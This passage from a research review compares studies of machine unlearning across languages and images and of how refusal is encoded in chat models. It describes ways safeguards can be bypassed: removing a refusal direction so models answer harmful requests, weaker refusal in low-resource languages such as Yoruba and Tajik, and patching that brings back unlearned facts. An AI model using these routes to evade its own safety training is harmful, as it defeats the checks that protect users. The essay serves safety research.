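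*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* reports that forgetting transfers better between languages written in the same script. After Llama 3 had unlearned facts in English, its forgetting score was 0.174 on Hindi in Latin letters and 0.040 on Hindi in its own script. A score above 0.1 counts as forgetting. Aya-23 showed the same pattern on Chinese, scoring 0.153 in Latin letters and 0.046 in characters.

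Skow and colleagues also tried to cover six languages by unlearning in only three. Their first group was English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Only 4 of the 20 possible sets of three contain both English and Spanish, which share the Latin alphabet, yet all three models kept the most access to the targeted knowledge after unlearning with one of those four. In a second group, with Arabic, English, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, the worst set for each model also included at least two languages that share a script. These rankings come from one training run per set, and some sets were nearly tied. Still, they suggest that the effects of unlearning in two languages with the same script largely overlap.

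### Unlearning through a language the model can hardly answer in

Most of Skow and colleagues' models unlearned the facts in the language in which they had learned them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* varies the language of learning and the language of unlearning separately. The researchers taught TOFU to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in one of five languages. They then trained it, in the same language or another, to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers about two of TOFU's fictional authors. A separate model scored Qwen2.5's answers from 0 to 100 for whether they meant the same as the correct ones.

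The table gives the change in the score when the questions were in the language of teaching.

| Taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
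| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning nearly always worked when it was done in the language the model was taught in. Unlearning in another language left most of the knowledge accessible, with two large exceptions. Unlearning in English cut the German-taught model's score by almost half and the Turkish-taught model's by more than half.

Training the Turkish-taught model not to answer English questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, even though it had scored only 11 when asked in English. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, the English questions reached the knowledge, but the model failed to put the answer into English. To test this, the researchers asked the original models questions in one language and told them to answer in the language they had been taught in. The Turkish-taught model gained 33 points on English questions. An English-taught model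 gained 61 points on German questions, having scored 11 when it answered in German.

So a low score on a route can mean that the model retrieves the fact but cannot express it, much as Jules F. could mime putting on a boot but called it a hat. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show more transfer of unlearning (a correlation of 0.50), which loosely supports the explanation.

Names may also explain part of the pattern. English, German and Turkish use Latin letters, so an author's name can look much the same in all three, and a block that responds to the name would carry over. In the Turkish-taught model, unlearning in German did lower the score more than unlearning in Russian or Chinese. But in the German-taught model, unlearning in Turkish lowered the score by only 8 points, so a shared script is not enough to produce a large drop.

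### Why the studies disagree about transfer

In contrast with the Turkish result, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Amnesia* that forgetting mostly stays in the language used for unlearning. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse model the TOFU dataset in ten languages at once, then had it unlearn two of its invented writers in one language. One question asked what award the invented writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won. After unlearning in English, the model made up a "Pearl of the Persia award" when asked in English, but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, its English answer was garbled and its French answer kept repeating pieces of his name.

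*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* also reports that most methods fail outside the trained language, but infers that facts are stored mainly in a part of the model shared by all languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 facts in ten languages about real events from after its release, then tried six unlearning methods. They found that forgetting spread widely across languages, even when they wanted to limit it to one.

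Farashah and colleagues removed 1% of the facts. Shao and colleagues paired every fact to forget with a similar one to keep, such as a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton, so their models had to forget half of what they had just learned. This larger removal did more general harm. After unlearning with NPO, answers about the facts to keep were scored by their word overlap with the correct answers. The score stayed high in the trained language, at 0.739, but fell from 0.763 to 0.391 in the other languages. Accuracy on a multilingual reading test dropped from 80.9% to 56.7%. Some of the wide "forgetting" was therefore damage to languages that the retain loss did not cover.

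Unlearning can severely damage abilities that the retain loss doesn't cover. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, unlearning in English with gradient difference lowered Llama 3's general ability score only from 0.62 to 0.59 in English, but from 0.59 to 0.05 in Spanish.

How each study measures forgetting matters at least as much. Farashah and colleagues divide the likelihood of the correct answer after unlearning by its likelihood before. They do not subtract the likelihood that a model never taught the fact would give, so even complete forgetting leaves a ratio above zero. If the original likelihood was 0.9 and a never-taught model would give 0.15, complete forgetting would leave a ratio of about 0.17. With one variant of gradient difference, unlearning in Russian left a ratio of 0.20 in English, which could be nearly complete forgetting. Unlearning in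 English left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian. Some effects across languages were therefore considerable, though most were small.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* uses TOFU's p-value instead. It describes this as a comparison with the original model, but the original model scores around 10⁻¹⁵, so the comparison must be with a model that was never taught the facts, as in TOFU. A low p-value means only that the unlearned model's outputs differ from that model's, which may be because the facts survive or because the unlearned model is badly damaged. Gradient ascent left Llama 3 with a general ability score of zero and still counted as failing to forget. The finding that most methods fail across languages is therefore weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seems.

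The same choice of standard changes how Shao and colleagues' results look. They call the forgetting incomplete, because word overlap stayed higher in other languages than in the trained one (0.111 against 0.081 for NPO). But a never-taught model scored 0.208 in their test, and all six methods ended below that on average. In terms of residual access, NPO's figure for the other languages is

R = (0.111 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208) = −0.17

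Results for individual language pairs varied far more. With gradient difference, unlearning in English reduced the overlap in Bengali to 0.009, but unlearning in Bengali left an overlap of 0.519 in English.

The case for a store of knowledge shared across languages rests largely on a method called UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the model's weights that carry the facts to forget, separates them from directions that other tasks need, and projects them out. Applied in English, it passed the 0.1 threshold in Spanish (0.197) and Italian (0.249), where every loss-based method scored far below it. Projection only removes something, so it is closer to a lesion than to ordinary unlearning. Its effects help locate the knowledge, while the effects of loss-based training help locate the block that training added. A model can hold a fact in a shared store while training blocks its expression in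 only one language, which would reconcile most of these results. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* offers further support, finding that unlearning changed hidden states mainly in the later layers.

Translation may have made the forgetting look more language-bound than it was. In Farashah and colleagues' French questions, the writer's name, "Al-Kuwaiti", became "Al-Koweïtien", which might not trigger a block that responds to the original name.

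Whether unlearning carries over to other languages also depends on what the model has to forget. When Farashah and colleagues targeted stereotypes about nationalities instead of information about authors, unlearning in English reduced stereotyped answers in every language they tested. The training rewarded the model for choosing "Unknown" across many questions. A general habit of choosing "Unknown" doesn't require the model to block any particular name, so it may carry over to other languages more easily.

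### Deleting neurons compared with further training

If unlearning blocks particular languages while the facts sit in a store that all languages share, deleting part of that store should carry over to other languages better than unlearning by training does. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Knowledge Beyond Language*. They taught Llama 3.1 facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then made it forget some of the facts in all eight, either by training or by pruning, which deletes selected parts of the network. They also tested it in Spanish and Afrikaans, which they had used for neither teaching nor unlearning.

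Their main score is the probability that a randomly chosen fact from the forget set looks more forgotten than a randomly chosen fact from the retain set. The original model scored close to 0.5, the level expected by chance.

| Method | Eight trained languages, 1% to forget | Two other languages, 1% to forget | Eight trained languages, 5% to forget | Two other languages, 5% to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
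| Gradient difference | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Pruning | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

When 1% of the data had to be forgotten, NPO did better than pruning in the trained languages but worse in the other two. At 5%, pruning did better in both groups of languages.

But pruning was far less precise. Hwang and colleagues measured how exclusively the facts that looked most forgotten came from the forget set. With a 1% forget set, NPO scored 0.88 in the trained languages and pruning scored only 0.12. Pruning had damaged many facts it was supposed to leave alone. This fits the suspicion that no set of neurons holds only the forget set, and that a very precise loss is more likely to come from a block. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one model and one pruning method.

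### Pictures as a route

Replacing a name with a photograph changes the input more than translating it does. A model such as LLaVA turns an image into vectors that enter its language model alongside the text, so a photograph of an invented author contains none of the tokens that spell the author's name. If unlearning from text created a block triggered by the name, the photograph should bypass it, and the model should behave like T.O.B., who could describe animals from pictures but not from their spoken names. If the block acts later, on the words of the answer, the model should fail with the photograph too.

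Researchers have already extended unlearning benchmarks to models that take images, including benchmarks with fictitious faces, as Shao and colleagues note. A difference between results with pictures and with text needs careful interpretation, because a model can recognise an invented author's face only after training on examples that pair the face with facts. Those examples can create a second store of the facts, which unlearning from text does not change. Success with the photograph would then be as ambiguous as T.O.B.'s case, in which pictures and words may have drawn on one store or two.

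A picture can also help a model guess. Suppose that a never-taught model gets an author's birthplace right 15% of the time from the name and 30% from a photograph, because the photograph shows a recognisable street. An unlearned model with the same two scores does twice as well with photographs, but its residual access is zero on both routes because it does no better than the never-taught model. Researchers therefore have to test the never-taught model on the same pictures, just as a clinician should ask how much a healthy person unfamiliar with an object could work out by looking at it.

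### Whether a spared route means an intact store

A patient who can still reach knowledge by some route has kept at least some of it. The same is true of an unlearned model if it does better by that route than a model that was never taught the knowledge. To say that the knowledge is intact is a stronger claim. An R of 0.96 in Hindi script makes that claim plausible for the fact about Kalkidan Abera, but an R of 0.4 could mean that training partly blocked the fact, partly damaged it, or both.

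Even a well-preserved answer in another language may come from a separate copy of the fact. Farashah and colleagues taught each fact in ten languages, so the model may have stored what it learned about the Prix Goncourt partly in a form specific to French. Unlearning in English could then have erased the English copy and left the French one intact. If so, a correct answer in French would not show that the model still has the knowledge it once used in English.

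Hwang and colleagues' design makes a separate copy of the facts less likely. Their model never saw the facts in Spanish or Afrikaans, so anything it knows about them in those languages must come from what it learned in the other eight, and the unlearning covered all eight. After NPO, when the model failed a fact in one of the trained languages, it still answered correctly in Spanish or Afrikaans 10% to 15% of the time on average. The exact rate depended on how many facts it had to forget. The natural explanation is that the block does not cover the two extra languages. But the figure is not corrected for lucky guesses, and a model will sometimes guess attributes such as nationality and pet ownership correctly.

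Training can also maintain a model's access to facts in one language, which a lesion never does. When Shao and colleagues used NPO in Arabic to try to make a model forget facts in that language alone, the overlap score for the facts it was meant to keep was 0.596 in Arabic and averaged 0.030 in the other languages. A clinician whose patient had lost nine languages and kept one might conclude that the remaining language has its own store. In this model, Arabic still worked because the retain loss rewarded correct answers only in Arabic.

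### Failing every time, and failing in other words

When a patient repeatedly fails on the same items, clinicians take it as a sign that the stored knowledge is lost. Repeating a question to a model provides almost no further evidence, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every time. The nearest equivalent to a second session with a patient is rewording the question.

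Shao and colleagues wrote four wordings of every question, used only one in training and compared the model's answers to it with its answers to the other three. For the facts the model was meant to forget, average word overlap on the new wordings was between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the trained one. A clinician would call that consistent failure and suspect that the knowledge was gone.

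The inference fails for a model because a rewording normally keeps the name of the person or event, so a reliable block would respond to all four versions. In Skow and colleagues' experiment, RMU removed all measurable access on the trained route, on average, but only 63.5% when both question and answer changed language. Failure is more informative when it holds across languages and scripts as well as wordings, because a block would then have to detect more kinds of input, although the developer can train a block on those inputs too.

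The choice of language made a large difference in Hwang and colleagues' results. When the model had to forget 3% of the facts, it could still answer 44% of those it failed in Tamil when asked in another trained language, averaged over the other seven. For facts it failed in English, the figure was 17%. English failures thus look like better evidence of real forgetting. But part of the gap may arise because the score counts every wrong answer as forgotten, including answers to questions the model could never answer in Tamil.

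Rewording a question is also the cleanest kind of cue because, unlike giving the opening sound of a word, it adds no new information if the meaning stays the same. If a rewording brought an answer back, the model must still have held that answer, but rewordings brought little back.

Skow and colleagues found that some wordings leave the correct answer more likely than others. After SimNPO, questions that used a different modal verb construction made the correct answer more likely than other versions of the same question did in 67.6% of comparisons. That was down from 77.7% before unlearning, so these were probably just easier questions. Versions that reorganised the sentence structure are better candidates for getting past a block on the answer, since their rate rose from 37.3% to 44.2%. Even when a wording makes the correct answer more likely, the model may still fail to give it.

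Another kind of cue tells the model which language to answer in. This helped in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, but in Shao and colleagues' experiment it lowered average word overlap for the facts to forget from 0.066 to 0.024. The results are compatible because the first experiment used models that had not yet unlearned anything and directed them to the one language in which they had learned the facts. Shao and colleagues' model had learned the facts in all ten languages, so no language had that advantage. Switching only made the answer harder to produce, and overlap fell for the facts to keep as well. A cue can therefore fail because it makes the task harder.

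## Refusal in released chat models

Translating or rewording a question tests a model only through its answers, and the results are often consistent with either suppression or partial damage. Refusal is easier to interpret because refusal training aims to make a model withhold an answer, not to remove the knowledge behind it. Several companies have released the weights of their chat models, so researchers can examine the hidden states while a model refuses.

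### A direction that tracks refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

r = average(h_harmful) − average(h_harmless)

Adding r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. When r was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing, and their other abilities changed little. This matters for the clinical comparison because the models answered without any new teaching, so refusal training had not erased their ability to answer. It doesn't show that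 every withheld fact is intact, because many of the test requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a president, call for writing rather than any particular fact.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which showed that the single direction was a simplification. They call these families cones. A cone contains every combination, with positive weights, of a few perpendicular vectors. All the models had cones with up to five such vectors, although the effect on refusal weakened as the number of vectors grew, especially in small models.

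Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, since later layers may combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly any layer expresses the other. Several directions passed, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a double dissociation in behaviour alone. However, they note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also found that removing the original direction affected more than refusal. Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

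Models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding almost any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed more in how the refusals were worded than in how often they occurred. Some produced moral objections, while others produced statements that the task was impossible.

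When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their internal machinery.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

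At the last token of the request, the hidden states of these exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused. The two positions yield different directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

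Zhao and colleagues then designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request they added "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Qwen2 normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

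The switch to "Certainly" is the more convincing evidence. A general push towards refusal would favour "No", so the added vector probably changed how the model classified the request. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous because "No" is also a refusal word, so the refusal direction might have made the request look more harmful and still produced that answer.

In copies of the models that no longer refused harmful requests, the harmfulness signal had barely changed. Zhao and colleagues could use it to detect such requests even when the model's reply gave no sign of a problem.

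*HARC* (2026) supports the separation but finds that it depends on depth. The two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and furthest apart in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests how much of a model's moral information affects refusal by copying progressively larger parts of it from one run of an OLMo model into another. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single harm direction had been copied. The causal test covered only this model, and other model families showed exceptions. Still, the result suggests that a gate can depend on much less information than the model has about a request, as the filter for TOFU authors' names did.

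### What safety training changes

Two accounts from 2024 describe how training produces the block. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines a task with an object. The combination determines whether a request is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". In safety training, they trained the models to answer every unsafe request with the same "null" token.

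They examined the change in a layer's weights:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

This change had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions where the original weights produced little output. Jain and colleagues describe this as moving unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the set of directions that the weights map to zero.

A small example shows how this can create a gate. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, one for the task and one for danger, and its original weights pass on only the first. "Design a cycle" arrives as (2, 0) and "design a bomb" as (2, 1), but both leave as (2, 0). Now let the weight change ΔW multiply the danger number by 5 and write the result in the unused second place. The cycle request still gives (2, 0), but the bomb request now gives (2, 5). The task number is unchanged, and later layers can turn the 5 into a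 refusal.

As a check, Jain and colleagues added different multiples of ΔW to the original weights. Larger multiples made the model refuse unsafe requests more strongly but barely changed its behaviour on safe requests. Safe and unsafe requests also formed separate clusters in similar measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. These results roughly match the gating argument's prediction that training adds a component that acts mainly on the inputs it was meant to block.

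Jain and colleagues found that when a model failed to refuse an unsafe request, its hidden states resembled those for safe requests, and they concluded that the model processes the request as if it were safe. Later results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this depends on the position at which the hidden states are measured. At the end of the request, the model still represents many of these inputs as harmful, and the resemblance at later positions may only reflect that the model is about to answer.

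The other account concerns toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from which NPO derives, to train GPT-2 medium to continue text with civil language rather than abuse. The average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Lee and colleagues had identified 128 value vectors that promote toxic words. After training, these vectors were almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals, but their coefficients had fallen. In the two-vector example, this means keeping v₁ and lowering the number that multiplies it. They concluded that training bypasses the capability rather than removing it.

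Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, corrected this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic value vectors in the original models to their post-training averages. If Lee and colleagues had found the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

| Model | Share of the drop reproduced |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
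| Mistral 7B | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the hidden state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Some of the helpful shifts strengthened vectors that oppose toxic words. When Yang and colleagues copied all the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than it had under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma.

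The correction changes where the block is, but the toxic vectors still survive, since the value vectors stayed almost the same in all four models. No single small set of neurons does the blocking, so a researcher who looked only at the most toxic vectors would miss most of what training changed. The experiments also concern a style of writing, and none of these models learned to refuse anything.

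Safety training may strengthen a tendency to refuse that models already have. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models refuse 15% to 48% of harmful queries after only their initial training on text. In each model, the researchers isolated a circuit, a connected subset of the network, with less than 1% of the parameters. The circuit refused every harmful query when it ran alone, and the rest of the model refused none without it. This doesn't show that the circuit can tell harmful queries from harmless ones, because a circuit that refused everything would get the same result.

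If so, refusal is more similar than it first appears to the stroke that leaves an existing inhibitory connection stuck on. Unlike a stroke, though, safety training can adjust both the connection and the inputs that activate it.

### Why refusal is uneven across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages besides English. A direction computed from English requests controlled refusal in the other languages too, as did directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its rate of answering harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

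*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more languages, which have less text available for training. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding the English direction reduced harmful answers from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only roughly halved them in Bashkir (from 88% to 41%) and Tajik (from 92% to 43%). Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. This may be because the model rarely refuses in those languages, so comparing harmful with harmless requests reveals little about refusal.

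Wang and colleagues attribute the unevenness to how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measure this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each hidden state is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. Higher scores mean cleaner separation. The table combines some of their results with Ivanova's.

| Model | Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
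|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Ivanova's figures fit the explanation well. The Llama figures don't, because Llama answers far more harmful requests in Yoruba than in German even though Yoruba has the higher score. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that are tightly grouped but not clearly separated from harmless ones, so the score is at best a rough guide. The percentages also count any reply that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, the model did not refuse 24% of requests, while Ivanova's separate measure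 of attack success was 16%.

A model can detect harm even when separation is weak at the point where refusal arises. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in middle layers that languages share. A probe identified the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy in an early layer but only 40% in those middle layers. The change that produces a refusal comes later and in a nearly perpendicular direction, so detection can be fairly even across languages while refusal is not. Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer where refusal emerges, and they describe their analysis as downstream of harm recognition. Their results therefore can't show whether a model that answers a harmful prompt in Yoruba missed the harm or detected it without refusing.

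### Declining compared with not knowing

The inhibition account of bilingual aphasia fits refusal better than a storage deficit does, because the withheld answer can return without new learning. The differences between languages also count against lost knowledge. Damage should spare well-practised knowledge, but Qwen2.5 withholds answers most reliably in English, which presumably made up far more of its training data than Tajik did. Inhibition would produce this pattern if it works best in the languages where the model recognises requests best.

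Refusal only loosely resembles inhibition, though. In Pitres's account, a patient loses the use of a whole language, whatever the topic, while a refusing model declines only certain topics. It can discuss yoga but refuse to discuss weapons in the same language.

Patients and models also describe their failures differently. A patient who has lost knowledge typically reports not knowing, as P.P. did when she asked what America was. A refusing model usually says that it is declining, which is a sign to a tester that there may be something to withhold. The reason it gives is less reliable. Adding a vector to Gemma's hidden states made it call yoga dangerous, much as Jules F. insisted he was drawing a roof while he drew a tree.

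Training a model to answer "I don't know" as a form of unlearning produces replies like the patient's, but the training resembles refusal training. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, the null token could mean either "I decline" or "I don't know", and the training would be the same. One of their three methods used an unlearning loss that rewarded this token and penalised the original answer. This method changed the network in the same general way as the others, and it separated safe from unsafe inputs more widely than training on the null token alone did.

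However, the gate has to detect something different in each case. Harmful requests share a feature that models seem to represent before safety training begins, whereas twenty invented authors share only their place on the forget list. Training must therefore attach the "I don't know" reply to their names or to other details about them. This may be why such training in one language often failed to carry over to another, while a refusal direction from English works in many. The comparison is rough, because developers also train refusal on far more varied examples.

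Joad and colleagues' results don't show which mechanism a model relies on when it is trained to answer "I don't know." It might be the one that handles unanswerable questions, which still partly works when the safety direction is removed. Testing an unlearned model only for the safety direction could therefore miss what is blocking its answers.

A clinician can usually take a patient's "I don't know" as an honest report, but when a model has been trained to give that reply, it shows only that the training worked.

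## Measuring inside the model: is the fact still there?

Researchers can also intervene in the calculation that produces a model's answer. In activation patching, they copy hidden states or other intermediate values from one model into another and see how the second model's answer changes. An unlearned model may give the right answer after a patch. Whether this shows that the fact was there all along depends on which model supplied the patch and what that model knew.

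### Restoring one component at a time

In an early experiment of this kind, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the network that unlearning changes. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, and for each model picked ten concepts it knew from its original training, such as Harry Potter for Llama and diabetes for OLMo. For each concept, they used gradient difference or DPO to train the model to unlearn 6,000 passages from its training text (for Llama, from a replica of it).

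They then put back the original model's version of one component, in five neighbouring layers at a time. The component was either the value vectors, the coefficients that multiply them, or the output of attention. They measured the effect with a recovery score:

recovery = 1 − D(restored) / D(unlearned)

D is the average squared difference between a model's scores for the next token and the original model's scores. In the two-vector example, the original scores are (7, 1) and the suppressed scores are (1, 1), so D(unlearned) is (36 + 0) / 2 = 18. If a restoration brings the scores to (6, 1), D(restored) is 0.5 and the recovery is 0.97. A restoration that changes nothing has a recovery of 0.

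Restoring the value vectors recovered almost nothing, with a score below 0.001 in both models whichever layers Hong and colleagues chose. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Restoring attention gave an intermediate score of more than 0.3, but much of its effect was indirect, because restoring attention in one layer changes the coefficients that later layers compute. When the researchers held the other components at their unlearned values, restoring attention recovered at most about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the last layers' coefficients still recovered 0.8 or more.

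Hong and colleagues infer that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it. If unlearning had corrupted the value vectors, restoring the originals should have helped, but it didn't. A change in the coefficients looks like a change in retrieval, as in the suppressed state of the two-vector example.

There is good evidence that the value vectors survived, but this does not by itself establish that the facts survived. In the example of Ana and Ben, v₁ is used for both authors. It is part of a fact about Ana only because her name is linked to it, and that link depends on the keys and the layers that feed them. Training could destroy the link and leave v₁ untouched. Restoring v₁ would then recover nothing, and restoring its coefficient would recover everything, which is the pattern the experiment found.

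### Bringing back a class the network never learned

*Suppression or Deletion* tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. Each classifier was a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large picture collection, and then fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes. The class to forget was birds in the CIFAR-10 dataset and petrol pumps in the ImageNette dataset.

To find what the network encodes about birds, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. They picked out the features most specific to birds. Deleting these from the original classifier lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and hardly affected the other nine classes. For each bird picture they then changed those features in the unlearned classifier:

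new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

A multiplier of 1 restores the original value. With a multiplier of 10, a feature that measures 3 in the original classifier and 1 in the unlearned one becomes 21.

On each dataset, eight of the 12 classifiers then recognised more than 80% of the forgotten class in at least one of the three layers tested. For a method that gives the forget set random labels, recognition rose from 0% to 100% on birds. It stayed at 0% in every layer, on both datasets, for a method that resets some layers, and *Suppression or Deletion* counts this as real deletion.

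That zero may not mean the information about birds is gone, because the test inserts features at one layer and relies on later layers to turn them into a label. If the reset layers come after the insertion point, the classifier would fail the test even if its earlier layers still encoded birds perfectly.

The researchers had fine-tuned one of the eight restorable classifiers from the pretrained network without any bird pictures, so it serves as the never-taught reference. It should not have been restorable, but its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Its accuracy on petrol pumps rose from 0% to 99.0% in the best layer.

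The researchers attribute this to robust features that the classifier inherited from pretraining and that remain when a class is left out of fine-tuning. This would make the reference less "never-taught" than its name implies. But it explains only where the features came from, not how they became connected to the "bird" label. Pretraining can't have made that connection, because the retrained classifier never had a reason to call anything a bird. Perhaps multiplying the difference by ten produces a hidden state so unlike those of the other nine classes that the classifier picks the tenth label by default. Amplifying unrelated features by the same amount could test this.

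A network that was never taught a class can look as if it remembers it, even without pretraining. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. The classifier never predicted the missing class. They then froze its features and trained a linear probe on them with examples of all ten classes, and the probe identified 77.4% of the pictures from the missing class. The features the network had learned for telling the other nine classes apart also separated the tenth. For a single class of CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the never-taught network (85.2%) than on the original network, which had been taught the class (75.0%).

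The residual-access formula from the language experiments can correct for this. The table applies it to some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Classifier | Linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten class | Residual (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 1 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 0.91 |
| Never taught the class | 77.4% | 0 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain loss | 67.1% | −0.62 |

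The score of 67.1% is lower than that of a network that never had the knowledge, so it doesn't show that much knowledge survived. The random-label classifier, however, does seem to have kept most of what it learned about the class.

Gao and colleagues also applied unlearning methods to the final layer alone. Several methods still brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, although every feature below that layer was unchanged. They prove that, in an idealised network with fixed features, one form of gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's output weights to point directly away from that class's features. This is the same kind of change as the reversed connection in the two-vector example.

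### A patch can carry the answer

The never-taught classifier suggests a general objection to patching. A patch taken from a model that contains the fact may itself contain the fact, so the receiving model need not have stored it.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *TULIP* that a single hidden state is enough to supply a missing fact. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU and another on everything except a twentieth of TOFU's authors. They gave the second copy a question about one of the missing authors, together with the correct answer up to some point, and had it predict the next token. It got 61% of the tokens right, since much of a sentence such as "The author's full name is…" follows from the question and from grammar. When they replaced its hidden state at the last position, in one layer, with the first copy's, its accuracy rose to 100%.

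Success in the final layer is unremarkable, because by then the hidden state already determines the output. But for many tokens the graft worked from an earlier layer onwards, and the starting layer varied widely between tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model first forms an answer and then reads it out, and that even a model never taught the fact can do the reading out. They argue that unlearning methods should disrupt the forming and leave the reading out alone. The experiment also implies that a successful graft does not by itself show that the receiving model retained a fact after unlearning.

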